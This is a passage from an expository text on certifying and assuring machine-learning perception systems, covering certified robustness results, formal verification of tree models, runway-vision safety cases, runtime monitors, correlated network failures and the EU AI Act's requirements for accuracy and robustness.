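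SortNet's robustness certificates come from its design. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, none of the network's scores can change by more than ε, so the prediction stays the same whenever the top score leads by more than 2ε. SortNet does better than interval-based methods at ε = 8/255 but worse at ε = 2/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at the larger ε.

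The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, AD-CERT reaches 99.3% standard and 98.5% certified accuracy, compared with 99.5% standard accuracy for ordinary training. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with a budget of only 1/255, CC-Dist reaches 28.6% standard and 14.1% certified accuracy. No result in the CIFAR-10 table comes near the record holder for accuracy under attack at 8/255, which has 93.7% standard and 73.7% robust accuracy. However, that network is far larger and was trained on far more images.

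### Fragility, loose proofs and restricted models

A gap between ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy can have three sources. The network may really be fragile, the proof may be too loose to show that it is robust, or the developers may have restricted the network to make the proof possible. Melis and colleagues report standard accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy for AD-CERT, along with the first two for its teacher, which has the same architecture. With Mao and colleagues' figure for ordinary training, this is enough for a rough breakdown, in percentage points:

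| | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, ordinary training | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Lost by changing to adversarial training | −2.6 | −17.7 |
| Lost by changing to certified training | −9.5 | −19.9 |
| Right as they stand, but an attack succeeds | −10.8 | −17.0 |
| Right, no attack succeeds, but no proof | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Certified accuracy | 65.1 | 35.8 |

The attack row shows the loss from true fragility. The row below it is an upper bound on the loss from loose proofs, since a better attack might break some of those images. The certified-training row shows the loss from restricting the model, which is the largest single loss at 8/255.

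The gap between measured and provable robustness is small here only because certified training restricted the model. The teacher withstands attacks on 42.0% of images at 8/255, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images that Melis and colleagues tried. Certified training closed almost all of this gap, but it reduced accuracy under attack by 5.3 percentage points and standard accuracy by 19.9. If a certifier required proofs at this perturbation budget, the developers would have to replace a network that misclassifies 26% of unaltered images with one that misclassifies 46%.

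The weight on the IBP loss controls the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness. When Melis and colleagues lowered it on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly, but then collapsed as the proofs began to fail.

### Inputs and changes outside the certificate

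A certificate guarantees only that the model's output is stable near the input the verifier examined, and that output may be wrong. Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore only an estimate of certified accuracy on new images from the same source. To get a guarantee for each new image, an operator would have to compute a certificate while the system was running. If each certificate took 110 seconds, a camera taking ten pictures a second would produce 1,100 more before the first certificate was ready.

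The norm also excludes many ordinary changes, so a certificate for small changes to every pixel gives no assurance about them. Thin fog that lightens every pixel by 30 brightness steps lies well outside a budget of 8/255. Rotating a picture slightly can turn a dark pixel at the edge of an object into a bright one, which is nearly the largest ℓ∞ change possible. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the example of a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which people still read easily but networks may not.

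A network with certificates may still cope with such changes. Mao and colleagues tested networks trained on MNIST on 15 kinds of corruption absent from their training data. Certified training helped a great deal with some and clearly hurt with others, and both certified and adversarial training failed on changes in brightness. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not reliably do better on the corrupted digits, so developers have to test for these conditions separately.

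### Proofs over the whole input range

With few inputs and a simple model, a proof can cover every possible input, and the property need not involve a norm. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, studied models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways towards a free face, such as a riverbank. The data describe 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake by groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, slope and strength of shaking. Kumar specified four properties:

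- A: the model never predicts spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep.
- B: stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- C: the model never predicts spreading more than 2.5 kilometres from a free face when shaking is below 0.35 g.
- D: the same as C, but only for flat ground.

The models were sets of decision trees and explainable boosting machines, which add up step functions of one or two inputs. Both divide the input range into a finite number of boxes with a constant output in each, so a solver can check all of them exactly. Most checks on the trees took under five seconds. Kumar then constrained some models during training so that certain inputs could move the prediction in only one direction:

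| Model | Accuracy | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, unconstrained | 82.5% | None |
| Boosting machine, unconstrained | 80.1% | None |
| Boosting machine, shaking constrained | 70.5% | B |
| Trees, three inputs constrained | 69.3% | B |
| Boosting machine, all four inputs constrained | 67.2% | B, C and D |

Since 58% of the sites did not spread, a model that always predicted "no spreading" would be right 58% of the time. The constraints therefore removed between 43% and 58% of the models' accuracy gain over that baseline. The last model narrowly failed property A, giving a 50.3% probability of spreading at a depth of 5.003 metres.

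Kumar also compared 33 variants on property B alone, using 120 sampled profiles, and found none with both accuracy above 80% and full compliance. Only the five models in the table were tested on all four properties.

The conflict is probably narrower than it looks in the table. Properties A, C and D fix the answer in a stated region, so a developer could enforce them with a conventional rule that overrides the model there. For C and D, this should barely reduce accuracy, because the region contains only four of the training sites. Property B requires a different model. However, the training and test sites come from the same earthquake, so some of the accuracy lost by enforcing B may reflect local patterns that would not help in the next one.

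### Certified accuracy and failures per flight hour

Certified accuracy can't be compared directly with aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. It is the share of test images that a network is proven to classify correctly even under the worst allowed change to each image. A failure rate counts how often failures occur in service, and a wrong classification causes a failure only if the rest of the system doesn't catch it. A certified accuracy of 65% therefore doesn't show that a network misses the aviation limit by a factor of hundreds of millions.

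With a perturbation budget of 0.1, AD-CERT leaves 1.47% of MNIST's handwritten digits without a certificate. A system reading ten digits a second would meet about 530 of these an hour. Even if nobody tampered with any digits, it would misread about 270 an hour, an error rate that the certificates don't measure.

Even with better training, the size of the test set would limit what a tester could conclude. If a network certified all 10,000 test images, the tester could be 95% confident only that fewer than 3 in 10,000 new images would lack a certificate. At ten images a second, that could still mean nearly 11 uncertified images an hour. The one in a thousand risk that a smoothing certificate is wrong is easier to reduce. When all the noisy copies of an image get the same label, using about three times as many copies reduces the risk to one in a billion for the same radius.

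Engineers also cannot assume that adding networks will multiply small failure probabilities together. Mao and colleagues counted the MNIST images that none of six certified networks could certify. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been no such images. They found 93 with a perturbation budget of 0.1 and 452 with a budget of 0.3. The networks fail on the same hard cases, as the separately written programs did in the Knight–Leveson experiment.

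A certificate can still contribute to a risk budget. Let x be the undisturbed picture and x′ the one that reaches the network. If the network has a correct certified output at x, and x′ is within ε of x, then the output at x′ is right too. So

P(wrong output) ≤ P(no correct certified output at x) + P(x′ is more than ε from x).

This has the same form as the stick pusher's budget, and it holds whether or not the two events are independent. The first entry, estimated from AD-CERT on CIFAR-10, is 34.9% for ε = 2/255 and 64.2% for ε = 8/255. Choosing a larger ε to cover more disturbances lowers the second entry but raises the first.

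## A runway-vision network: a risk budget whose entries move together

A risk budget like the stick pusher's is harder to keep for a neural network because the network's risks are coupled. Two studies describe what a safety case for such a network might contain. One covers a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along a runway, and the other covers a hypothetical system that reads airport signs.

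### Three cameras and a small network

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) design a system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft pointed along the runway while it slows down after touchdown. The team, mostly engineers at GE Aerospace, wrote the study for the FAA, but it isn't FAA policy.

The system has a camera on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centre line and its angle to that line. A filter in front of each network rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The flight management system combines the three pairs of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. A pilot can override the autopilot in only one of the system's two versions.

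The hazard assessment starts with two ways the system can fail, by providing no steering or by steering wrongly. Paul and colleagues class both as catastrophic, so they assume design assurance level A. They then trace these failures to the networks. A disturbance missing from the training data, such as noise or a tilted image, could make a network's estimate wrong. A change to the camera could make the filter reject its images, so that the network gives no estimate. They present these causes only as examples.

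Paul and colleagues report results for five versions of one small network. All the images come from a flight simulator and show a single runway from a camera on the right wing, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Four versions learned from one lighting condition each, and the fifth learned from all four. The figures below are squared errors that combine distance and angle, so lower is better, but they aren't probabilities of failure:

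| Test images | Trained on the same condition only | Trained on overcast only | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.32 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Afternoon | 3.27 | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Overcast | 1.17 | 1.17 | 2.73 |
| Night | 21.59 | 78.47 | 15.74 |

Suppose the developers start with the overcast network and find that it does badly at night. Training on all four conditions cuts the night error by four fifths, but the overcast error more than doubles and the morning error rises by almost a quarter. Paul and colleagues describe the fifth network's daytime results as comparable to those of the specialised networks, which is fair for the afternoon but less so for overcast skies.

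Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each column or condition comes from a single trained network. The largest layer has only 128 neurons, so a bigger network might improve at night without getting worse by day. The developers could instead keep the overcast network for overcast days and use another one at night. This would separate the two risks, but the aircraft would need to select the right network reliably. If it used the overcast network at night by mistake, the error would be five times that of the network trained on everything.

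### The sum holds, but the old entries don't

Let Rᵢ(θ) be the probability that a network with parameters θ gives a dangerously wrong output because of cause i. Then

P(dangerously wrong output) ≤ R₁(θ) + R₂(θ) + R₃(θ) + …

The bound holds for a learned function, as it does for the stick pusher, if the list of causes is complete and every entry refers to the same parameters. If the developers address the first cause by retraining, the parameters change from θ to θ′. The new bound is R₁(θ′) + R₂(θ′) + R₃(θ′) + …, and adding the new R₁ to the old R₂ and R₃ does not give a valid bound.

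In the following invented budget, the developers retrain a network to cope better with sensor noise:

| Cause of a dangerous error | Before (per 10,000 landings) | After, keeping the other old entries | After, measuring everything again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear conditions | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Fog | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Sensor noise | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 13 |

An assessor who kept the old entries would report that total risk had fallen by a quarter when it had actually risen. This pattern is realistic because Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved accuracy on noisy images but reduced it on foggy ones.

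Once the developers freeze the network's parameters, the entries change only if the operating conditions change. After each retraining, however, the developers have to measure every entry again, which takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the network errs on fewer than 1 in 10,000 foggy images, testers need about 30,000 independent foggy images without an error, and a similar number for each other condition.

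Repeated testing also makes the test data less informative. Paul and colleagues want separate data for development and final qualification, because developers who know the qualification data may produce a network that does well only on that data. If a network fails qualification and the developers retrain it in response, the same images are a weaker test the second time.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

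Conventional software developers trace each line of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for the parameters of a network. Paul and colleagues therefore build their safety argument on the Overarching Properties, three general properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't fit:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
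- **Correctness:** the implementation does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

For a network, intent covers the training data as well as the written requirements, because the data largely determine what the network does. Correctness depends on testing both the trained network and the version installed on the aircraft with the separate qualification data. Measured properties such as accuracy and robustness enter the safety case as evidence of correctness.

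Innocuity is the hardest of the three to show. Engineers can search conventional code for lines that no requirement explains, but they usually can't identify the superfluous parts of a network. Paul and colleagues instead ask engineers to identify every way the network could contribute to a hazard, including by giving a wrong answer to an ordinary image. Engineers must then address each one, either in the network and its filter or in the equipment that receives the output. Paul and colleagues concede that proving the list complete is hard.

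Two of their sample requirements deal with robustness. The training data must include all known *non-adversarial* variations that can affect the output, and the flight management system must announce a failure when all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The first requirement leaves out deliberate attacks and can also create the conflict seen in the overcast results, since adding variations to address one failure may worsen another. The test for correctness would reveal this only if the qualification data cover every condition and the testers repeat the whole test.

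Paul and colleagues regard their arguments as a good foundation that needs much more work. They leave several questions open, including how to calculate a network's failure probability the way engineers calculate one for an ordinary sensor. Without that probability, engineers have no number to enter for the network in the risk budget, however the rest of the argument is structured.

### Choosing between an accurate network and a robust one

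Suppose, for illustration, that the developers have two networks. The ordinary one errs on 5% of clean inputs and on every perturbed one. The robust one errs on 15% of clean inputs and 45% of perturbed ones. If a share q of inputs is perturbed, their error rates are

ordinary: 0.05(1 − q) + 1.00q

robust: 0.15(1 − q) + 0.45q.

The robust network adds 0.10 to the error rate on clean inputs and removes 0.55 on perturbed ones, so it errs less only if

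q > 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.55) ≈ 15%.

If one input in a hundred is perturbed, the ordinary network is wrong on about 6% of inputs and the robust one on about 15%. If half are perturbed, the error rates rise to 52.5% and 30%.

As in the earlier break-even examples, "perturbed" means the worst change within the budget. For fog and noise, the developers should instead use error rates measured under realistic disturbances. If the ordinary network errs on 30% of foggy images and the robust one on 25%, the robust network gains only 5 points in fog. It would then make fewer errors overall only if more than two thirds of the images were foggy.

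Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If an error on a perturbed input does w times as much harm as one on a clean input, the robust network causes less expected harm when

q > 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.55w).

In thick fog, the pilots may not be able to see that the system is steering wrongly. If that makes an error ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1.8%. If aircraft move so slowly in fog that an error does only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises to 65%. A developer who compares the two networks by their accuracies alone has implicitly set w to 1.

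Even with the right weights, the better network might still be unacceptable. Aviation sets a separate limit for each failure condition, so a low weighted total can't compensate for one entry above its limit. With error rates of several per cent, neither network could meet a level A limit without substantial help from the rest of the system.

### An attacker has no fixed rate

For natural disturbances, an airline can estimate q from weather records. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, define residual risk as a system's average failure rate over the situations it will meet. They distinguish natural variables from adversarial ones. The distribution of weather is much the same whichever network the aircraft carries, whereas an adversary's behaviour depends on the system.

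An attacker could do nothing for ten years and then tamper with the runway markings on one foggy evening. Estimated from the records, q would be zero until that evening, when its actual value would be close to 1 for every aircraft that landed. The attacker may also adapt to the developers' choice of network. If they install the robust one, the attacker can look for changes outside the network's budget or wait for a scene on which it still fails. The 45% error rate assumes that scenes come up at random, so an attacker who can choose the scene may succeed close to 100% of the time. The robust network still gives the attacker fewer opportunities, but the break-even formula doesn't measure that benefit.

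He and colleagues suggest assessing such variables in "reasonable worst cases", within the limits set by physics, law and knowledge of the field. A safety case could then give the risk from weather as a rate and, separately, state what an attacker with specified access could achieve. Merging the two would require a value of q that nobody can measure.

### Reading airport signs at three levels of risk

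The same network can need different levels of assurance depending on what the aircraft does with its output. Dmitriev and colleagues consider three uses in their study of airport signs: a system that reads signs aloud to the pilot needs level D, one that brakes automatically at a "do not enter" sign needs level C, and one that helps steer an autonomous aircraft needs level B or A.

They built the level D version from 500 simulated images, 150 of them for testing, and about 50 frames from real cockpit videos. It detected more than 99% of the signs in the combined test images. Even a perfect score on about 200 images would show only, with 95% confidence, that the network fails on fewer than 1.5% of images.

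The robustness tests used images with poor light or visibility, and the network passed if it either found the sign or reported nothing. This follows the aviation sense of robustness, in which rejecting an abnormal input may be the right response. Reporting nothing in fog is reasonable when the pilot is also reading the signs, but if the aircraft relies on the network to brake, it will drive past any sign the network doesn't report. A network that never detected anything in fog would pass the fog test and be useless for braking.

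To meet level C, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues added a second network in *Runway Sign Classifier*. The two networks have different designs, and different people trained them on images from different flight simulators. A conventional program compares the outputs and blocks them unless both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. Each network then needs to meet only level D.

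The two predicted boxes pass the comparison if the area they share is at least 0.32 of the total area they cover. Boxes of equal size pass if they overlap by about half. A stricter threshold would block more wrong outputs but also more correct ones. Dmitriev and colleagues based their choice of 0.32 on keeping the system available more than 95% of the time, not on a measured rate of dangerous errors.

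They conclude that learned systems can reach level C in this way. Of the 23 objectives they analysed, they met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network instead of the final code. They justified the other five, which include tracing requirements and measuring test coverage, by using two dissimilar networks. That justification depends on the strength of the evidence that the networks rarely make the same mistake.

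### Similar networks fail together

If two networks each err on 1% of images and their errors are independent, both err on 1 image in 10,000. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the error rate of each. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured correlations close to 0.6 between image classifiers even when they had separate training data, designs and training runs. At p = 1%, this gives a joint error rate of 0.6%, which is 60 times the independent figure. The second network removes only four errors in ten.

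These were small academic datasets, and the correlation may be different for networks with much lower error rates. But the classifiers differed from each other in much the same ways as the two sign readers do, so nobody should assume that the sign readers err independently without measuring it. Both sign readers also use the same forward-facing camera, so a dirty lens would affect them at once.

Different sensors help more. Gottschalk and colleagues reduced the correlation by giving their classifiers up to five different views of three-dimensional digits, though the combined system still fell well short of what independence would give. They could also train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but the individual networks then became less accurate, so these risks are coupled too.

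The runway alignment system's three cameras are mounted in different places, but darkness affects all of them. An infrared camera or radar would be a more dissimilar sensor than another ordinary camera. However, each added sensor also introduces new faults and more disagreements for the system to handle.

### Ten frames are not ten chances

A mistake on one video frame often recurs on the next, because the scene has hardly changed. *TaxiNet* is an experimental Boeing network that locates an aircraft relative to the centre line of a taxiway or runway. In a simulation in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), the network mistook another runway marking for the centre line, and the controller steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with an artificial patch, the aircraft reached its destination. A follow-up,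 *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), also found failures near the runway edges. On some runways, failures that occurred by day did not occur at night, because lights marked the centre line.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues added a check on TaxiNet's internal values. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. The check passed 82.1% of images. The network classified the aircraft's position correctly in 66% of those images, compared with 62% of all images, and its heading correctly in 76%, compared with 70%.

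Păsăreanu and colleagues treat each image as an independent draw. The probability that a given image and the next nine all fail is then 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. If each failure instead left the next image with a 90% chance of failing too, perhaps because the sun is shining into the camera, the probability would be 0.179 × 0.9⁹, or about 7%. They state the independence assumption openly, but their estimate of how often the system aborts depends heavily on it.

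The ten-cycle rule in the runway alignment system has a related weakness. It doesn't apply if all three networks mistake the same marking for the centre line, because they then agree, or if two of them agree on a wrong position. Shortening the ten cycles would give earlier warning of real disagreements but would also announce more failures that would have corrected themselves.

### Monitors that reject images

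A runtime monitor checks each image or output during operation and rejects those that look unreliable. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain. The second checks whether image properties such as brightness are within the usual range of the training images. The third compares the values in the network's last layer with those from correct detections.

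They counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported a false one. On 2,212 simulated test images, the first two columns below give shares of all images, and the last follows from them:

| Monitor | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
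| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Last-layer values | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors roughly halves the number of wrong outputs that get through, mostly because the monitors reject 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have let through wrong outputs on 12.0% of all images, instead of 10.5%. An output that passes all three monitors is therefore only slightly more reliable than one from the unmonitored network.

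The monitor of image properties rejected outputs much more often on disturbed images. In medium fog, it cut accepted errors from 26.1% of images to 6.2%, but it also rejected correct outputs for 58.7% of images. With the mildest noise, it let through no errors because it rejected nearly every image. Dario and colleagues consider such rejection acceptable where disturbances are rare, but conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

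The monitors' performance also depends on the network. If developers make the network more robust to noise, the monitor of image properties will still reject noisy pictures, but more of these rejections will be false alarms. The third monitor is trained on the network's internal values, so developers would have to rebuild it after retraining the network, and its entries in the risk budget can change each time.

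### Abstaining needs something to fall back on

A system that abstains gives no output where it might have given a wrong one. This is useful if a missing output does less harm than a wrong one, as with the sign reader that assists a pilot. In the runway alignment system, missing and wrong outputs are both catastrophic.

Without monitors, 20.2% of images lead to a wrong output. With all three monitors, 10.5% do, and another 40.8% lead to no output. If a missing output were as dangerous as a wrong one, the monitors would raise the dangerous share from 20.2% to 51.3%. A real system could briefly reuse its previous estimate when an output is missing, but fog can last for the whole landing.

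A backup changes the calculation. Suppose it takes over whenever the monitors reject an image and fails in a share b of those cases. The combination is safer than the unmonitored network if

10.5 + 40.8b < 20.2,

so the backup has to fail in fewer than 24% of the cases it receives. The test has to use those particular cases, since a pilot who steers well in sunshine may do much worse in the fog that caused the handover.

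Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that traditional safety engineering relies on a human to take over, and that an autonomous system may leave no time for this. A conventional backup could use radio guidance from the runway, which doesn't depend on light. It would lower the risk of having no steering but restrict the aircraft to runways with the equipment and add the risk of switching at the wrong moment. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report, assesses similar safeguards, including run-time assurance and contingency plans. It concludes that learned systems still need new standards and certification processes.

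### Excluding the difficult conditions

The developers could also narrow the operational design domain. Excluding night landings would remove the largest error in the runway alignment results from the budget. They could then retrain on daytime images alone, which might also reduce the overcast error, so the coupling could help them here.

A pilot has to carry out the excluded landings without the system, or the aircraft has to go elsewhere, and the safety case should count any risk this adds. The aircraft must also recognise when it is outside the domain. Dario and colleagues' definition requires clear daylight, good weather, a fully visible runway and a suitable position, but their data allowed the monitor to check only position and attitude. That check alone rejected about a fifth of the images on which the network was right. These rejections may not all count as false alarms, since a monitor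 that enforces a limit is supposed to reject images outside it, but the network's correct output goes unused either way.

### Can the rest of the system absorb the trade-off?

Many safety engineers would say that the choice between two networks matters less than the preceding calculations imply, because safety is a property of the whole system. The textbook chapter *Safety* recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component. It borrows Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve can make the tank safer even with thinner walls. On this view, developers should worry less about the network's errors and more about what happens after an error.

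This is right for many uses. If a pilot can see every sign, a network that misses some in fog does little harm, and the developers can reasonably choose the more accurate network. The stick pusher's designers did something similar by assigning the early warning and the push to separate devices.

But a relief valve opens when the pressure is high, whatever the condition of the walls. The runway monitors don't respond nearly as reliably to the network's errors, and redundant networks tend to make the same ones. To show that the system absorbs a trade-off, its developers have to measure how often the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the output, how often the backup fails when the monitor triggers it, and how often the aircraft is left without guidance. They have to measure these rates for each operating condition, and again after retraining. Rueß and Burton add that the tolerances on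 a network's uncertainty must match what the other components can handle.

The chapter on safety describes two usual kinds of evidence: field trials and records of a careful engineering process. Process records can show that the developers considered fog, but they can't supply these joint failure rates. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) observe that safety arguments mix numbers with qualitative reasoning, so the level of residual risk they establish is often unclear. They also find no industry consensus on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a learned function. For the runway alignment system, the most important missing number is how often all three networks are wrong at once, which images from a single camera on the right wing can't provide.

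## European law and aviation rules: accuracy and robustness required together

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure at the same time. It sets no error rates or perturbation budgets, so the company that puts a system on the market (the provider) has to work out how much of each is enough. Aircraft have their own safety rules, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing new ones that apply the Act's requirements to aviation.

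A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that other EU safety laws cover, or because it belongs to a list of sensitive uses, such as managing road traffic. Suppose a company sells a network that watches a road tunnel through cameras and warns the operators when a car has stopped. The company retrains the network to cope better with disturbances and tests both versions on images that each show a stopped car. The figures are invented:

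| Test images | Original network: cars missed per 1,000 | Retrained network: cars missed per 1,000 | Term in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10 | 30 | Accuracy |
| Haze, glare or a dirty lens | 200 | 120 | Robustness |
| Worst change an attacker can make within a small budget | 1,000 | 450 | Cybersecurity |

### Accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs

*Article 15*, in the official text published by the European Commission, mainly requires systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics they used. Article 13, on transparency, requires the instructions to cover the tested levels of robustness and cybersecurity too.

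Paragraph 4 of Article 15 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible remedies. Paragraph 5 covers attempts to manipulate the system, for instance by corrupting its training data or making small harmful changes to its inputs.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that robustness in machine learning usually covers both accidents and attacks, whereas the Act places resistance to attacks under cybersecurity. A provider who reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack therefore gives evidence about cybersecurity in the legal sense, and very little about robustness.

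The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the AI Act builds treated resistance to attacks as part of "technical robustness and safety". The Commission moved it to cybersecurity only in its first draft of the Act. The older EU Cybersecurity Act still defines cyber threats to include accidental ones. Because a certificate under that law can count as proof of cybersecurity under the AI Act, Nolte and colleagues expect some confusion about what the certificate must cover.

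In practice, reducing one risk in the tunnel table can increase another. A provider could retrain a network to satisfy paragraph 5 and make it worse under paragraph 4. In Yin and colleagues' tests, for example, adversarial training made networks perform worse on foggy images. If a security team tests for attacks and another team for bad weather, both need to test the same version of the network.

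### Does "appropriate" permit a balance?

Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of robustness, but paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Following paragraph 4 literally could lead to absurd choices. Suppose a third tunnel network misses 115 of every 1,000 cars in haze and 100 of every 1,000 in clear images. It is slightly more resilient than the retrained network, which misses 120 in haze, but it misses more than three times as many cars in clear conditions.

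Nolte and colleagues conclude that "as resilient as possible" specifies what "appropriate" means for robustness. On their reading, providers must still balance robustness against the other requirements, taking account of the system's purpose and the state of the art. This seems the better reading, since a duty to maximise robustness regardless of accuracy would conflict with paragraph 1, which requires both.

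Article 9, on risk management, supports it by requiring providers to consider how the requirements interact when applied together and to find "an appropriate balance" in meeting them. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to record the trade-offs providers made to comply. The Act thus lets providers strike a reasoned balance but requires them to write down their reasons. It doesn't specify what the balance should be, and Nolte and colleagues don't expect standards to specify one either.

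The tunnel figures show what the reasons might be. If 10% of the images are hazy, the original network misses 29 stopped cars in 1,000 and the retrained network misses 39. The retrained network misses fewer only if more than 20% of images are hazy. But the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a missed car is more dangerous in haze because approaching drivers can't see it either. If a miss in haze does five times as much harm, the threshold falls from 20% to about 5%. The retrained network is then the better choice for this tunnel, because 10% of its images are hazy.

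Attackers have no fixed rate, so the documentation would have to cover attacks separately, including what else protects the cameras.

Article 9 also limits how far the provider can trade one risk against another, because the residual risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. A low average risk doesn't make up for an unacceptable risk in haze, much as a low total in aviation doesn't make up for one failure condition above its limit. However, aviation rules set numerical limits for the worst failures, whereas the Act doesn't define "acceptable".

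Sometimes the provider can avoid the choice. Suppose the tunnel has sensors in the road that miss 50 stopped cars in 1,000, whatever the visibility. If the system uses the original network in clear air and switches to the sensors in haze, it misses 14 cars in 1,000, far fewer than either network alone. This assumes the system always recognises haze. Nolte and colleagues note that Article 15 applies to whole systems, while most research concerns single models. On their reading, providers assess each component and then combine the results. The provider also has to know how often the components fail together.

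An acceptable balance between accuracy and robustness can also become outdated, because providers must keep their risk management up to date as methods improve. On CIFAR-10, the loss of standard accuracy in the most robust networks fell from about 11 percentage points in 2019 to just over 2 in 2024. A provider who still accepted an 11-point loss would find it hard to justify, unless the newer method needed data or computing power they couldn't obtain.

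### A proposed duty to sell only undominated models

Critics of the Commission's 2021 draft wanted more than a duty to keep records. In *Improving Fairness and Cybersecurity in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Carovano and Meinke argued that accuracy, fairness and cybersecurity often unavoidably conflict, and that the draft ignored this. They feared that developers would choose whichever definitions and attacks interfered least with profit.

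They proposed banning the sale of any model that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that another model is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. They argued that such a model is a bad trade-off. To illustrate this, they trained models to predict job applicants' success from photographs of their faces, and plotted each model's error against its vulnerability to attack.

This rule would remove some clearly inferior products, but it wouldn't settle the tunnel case, because each tunnel network is better than the other at something and so both are on the frontier. Carovano and Meinke therefore add a principle of reasonableness. Developers would have to avoid extreme choices, such as a very accurate but very insecure model, and explain why they rejected the other models on the frontier. An official body could also set minimum levels for particular uses.

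The proposal is hard to apply across a whole market. Of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, only three are on the frontier, so a strict rule would ban the other 95, and each new record could make existing products illegal. If the rule compared only a company's own models, the company could satisfy it by training few of them. If the rule used separate scores for fog, noise, blur, attacks and each class of object, it would exclude very little, because almost every model is better than its rivals at something. Carovano and Meinke concede that nobody could observe the frontier for a general-purpose model, but they expect it to be observable once a developer puts the model to a specific use.

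The final Act requires providers to document trade-offs but not to stay on the frontier. In most cases providers also assess their own compliance before they sell a system, so an outsider may see the reasoning only if a market surveillance authority investigates.

### The choice of measure can decide the result

Nolte and colleagues describe a common way of measuring robustness, which is to subtract a model's accuracy on disturbed inputs from its accuracy on ordinary ones. A smaller gap counts as better robustness. But a model can also have a small gap because it is bad at both:

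| Network | Cars found, clear | Cars found, haze | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 80% | 19 points |
| Retrained | 97% | 88% | 9 points |
| Poor network | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| Network that never gives a warning | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The useless network is the most robust if robustness is measured by the gap in accuracy between conditions. Providers should report accuracy under each condition, because the gap alone doesn't show how accurate the network was to begin with.

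Accuracy is no easier to define. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) begins with an app whose makers claim it detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If two people in 1,000 have melanoma, an app that always reports "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate. According to the Commission's request for standards, accuracy in the Act means the system's ability to perform the task it was built for, which is broader than the share of correct outputs.

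Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four decisions that an evaluation can't avoid. For the tunnel network, they might look like this:

- **Metric.** If only one image in 1,000 shows a stopped car, a network that never warns anyone is 99.9% accurate. The share of stopped cars that the network finds is more informative.
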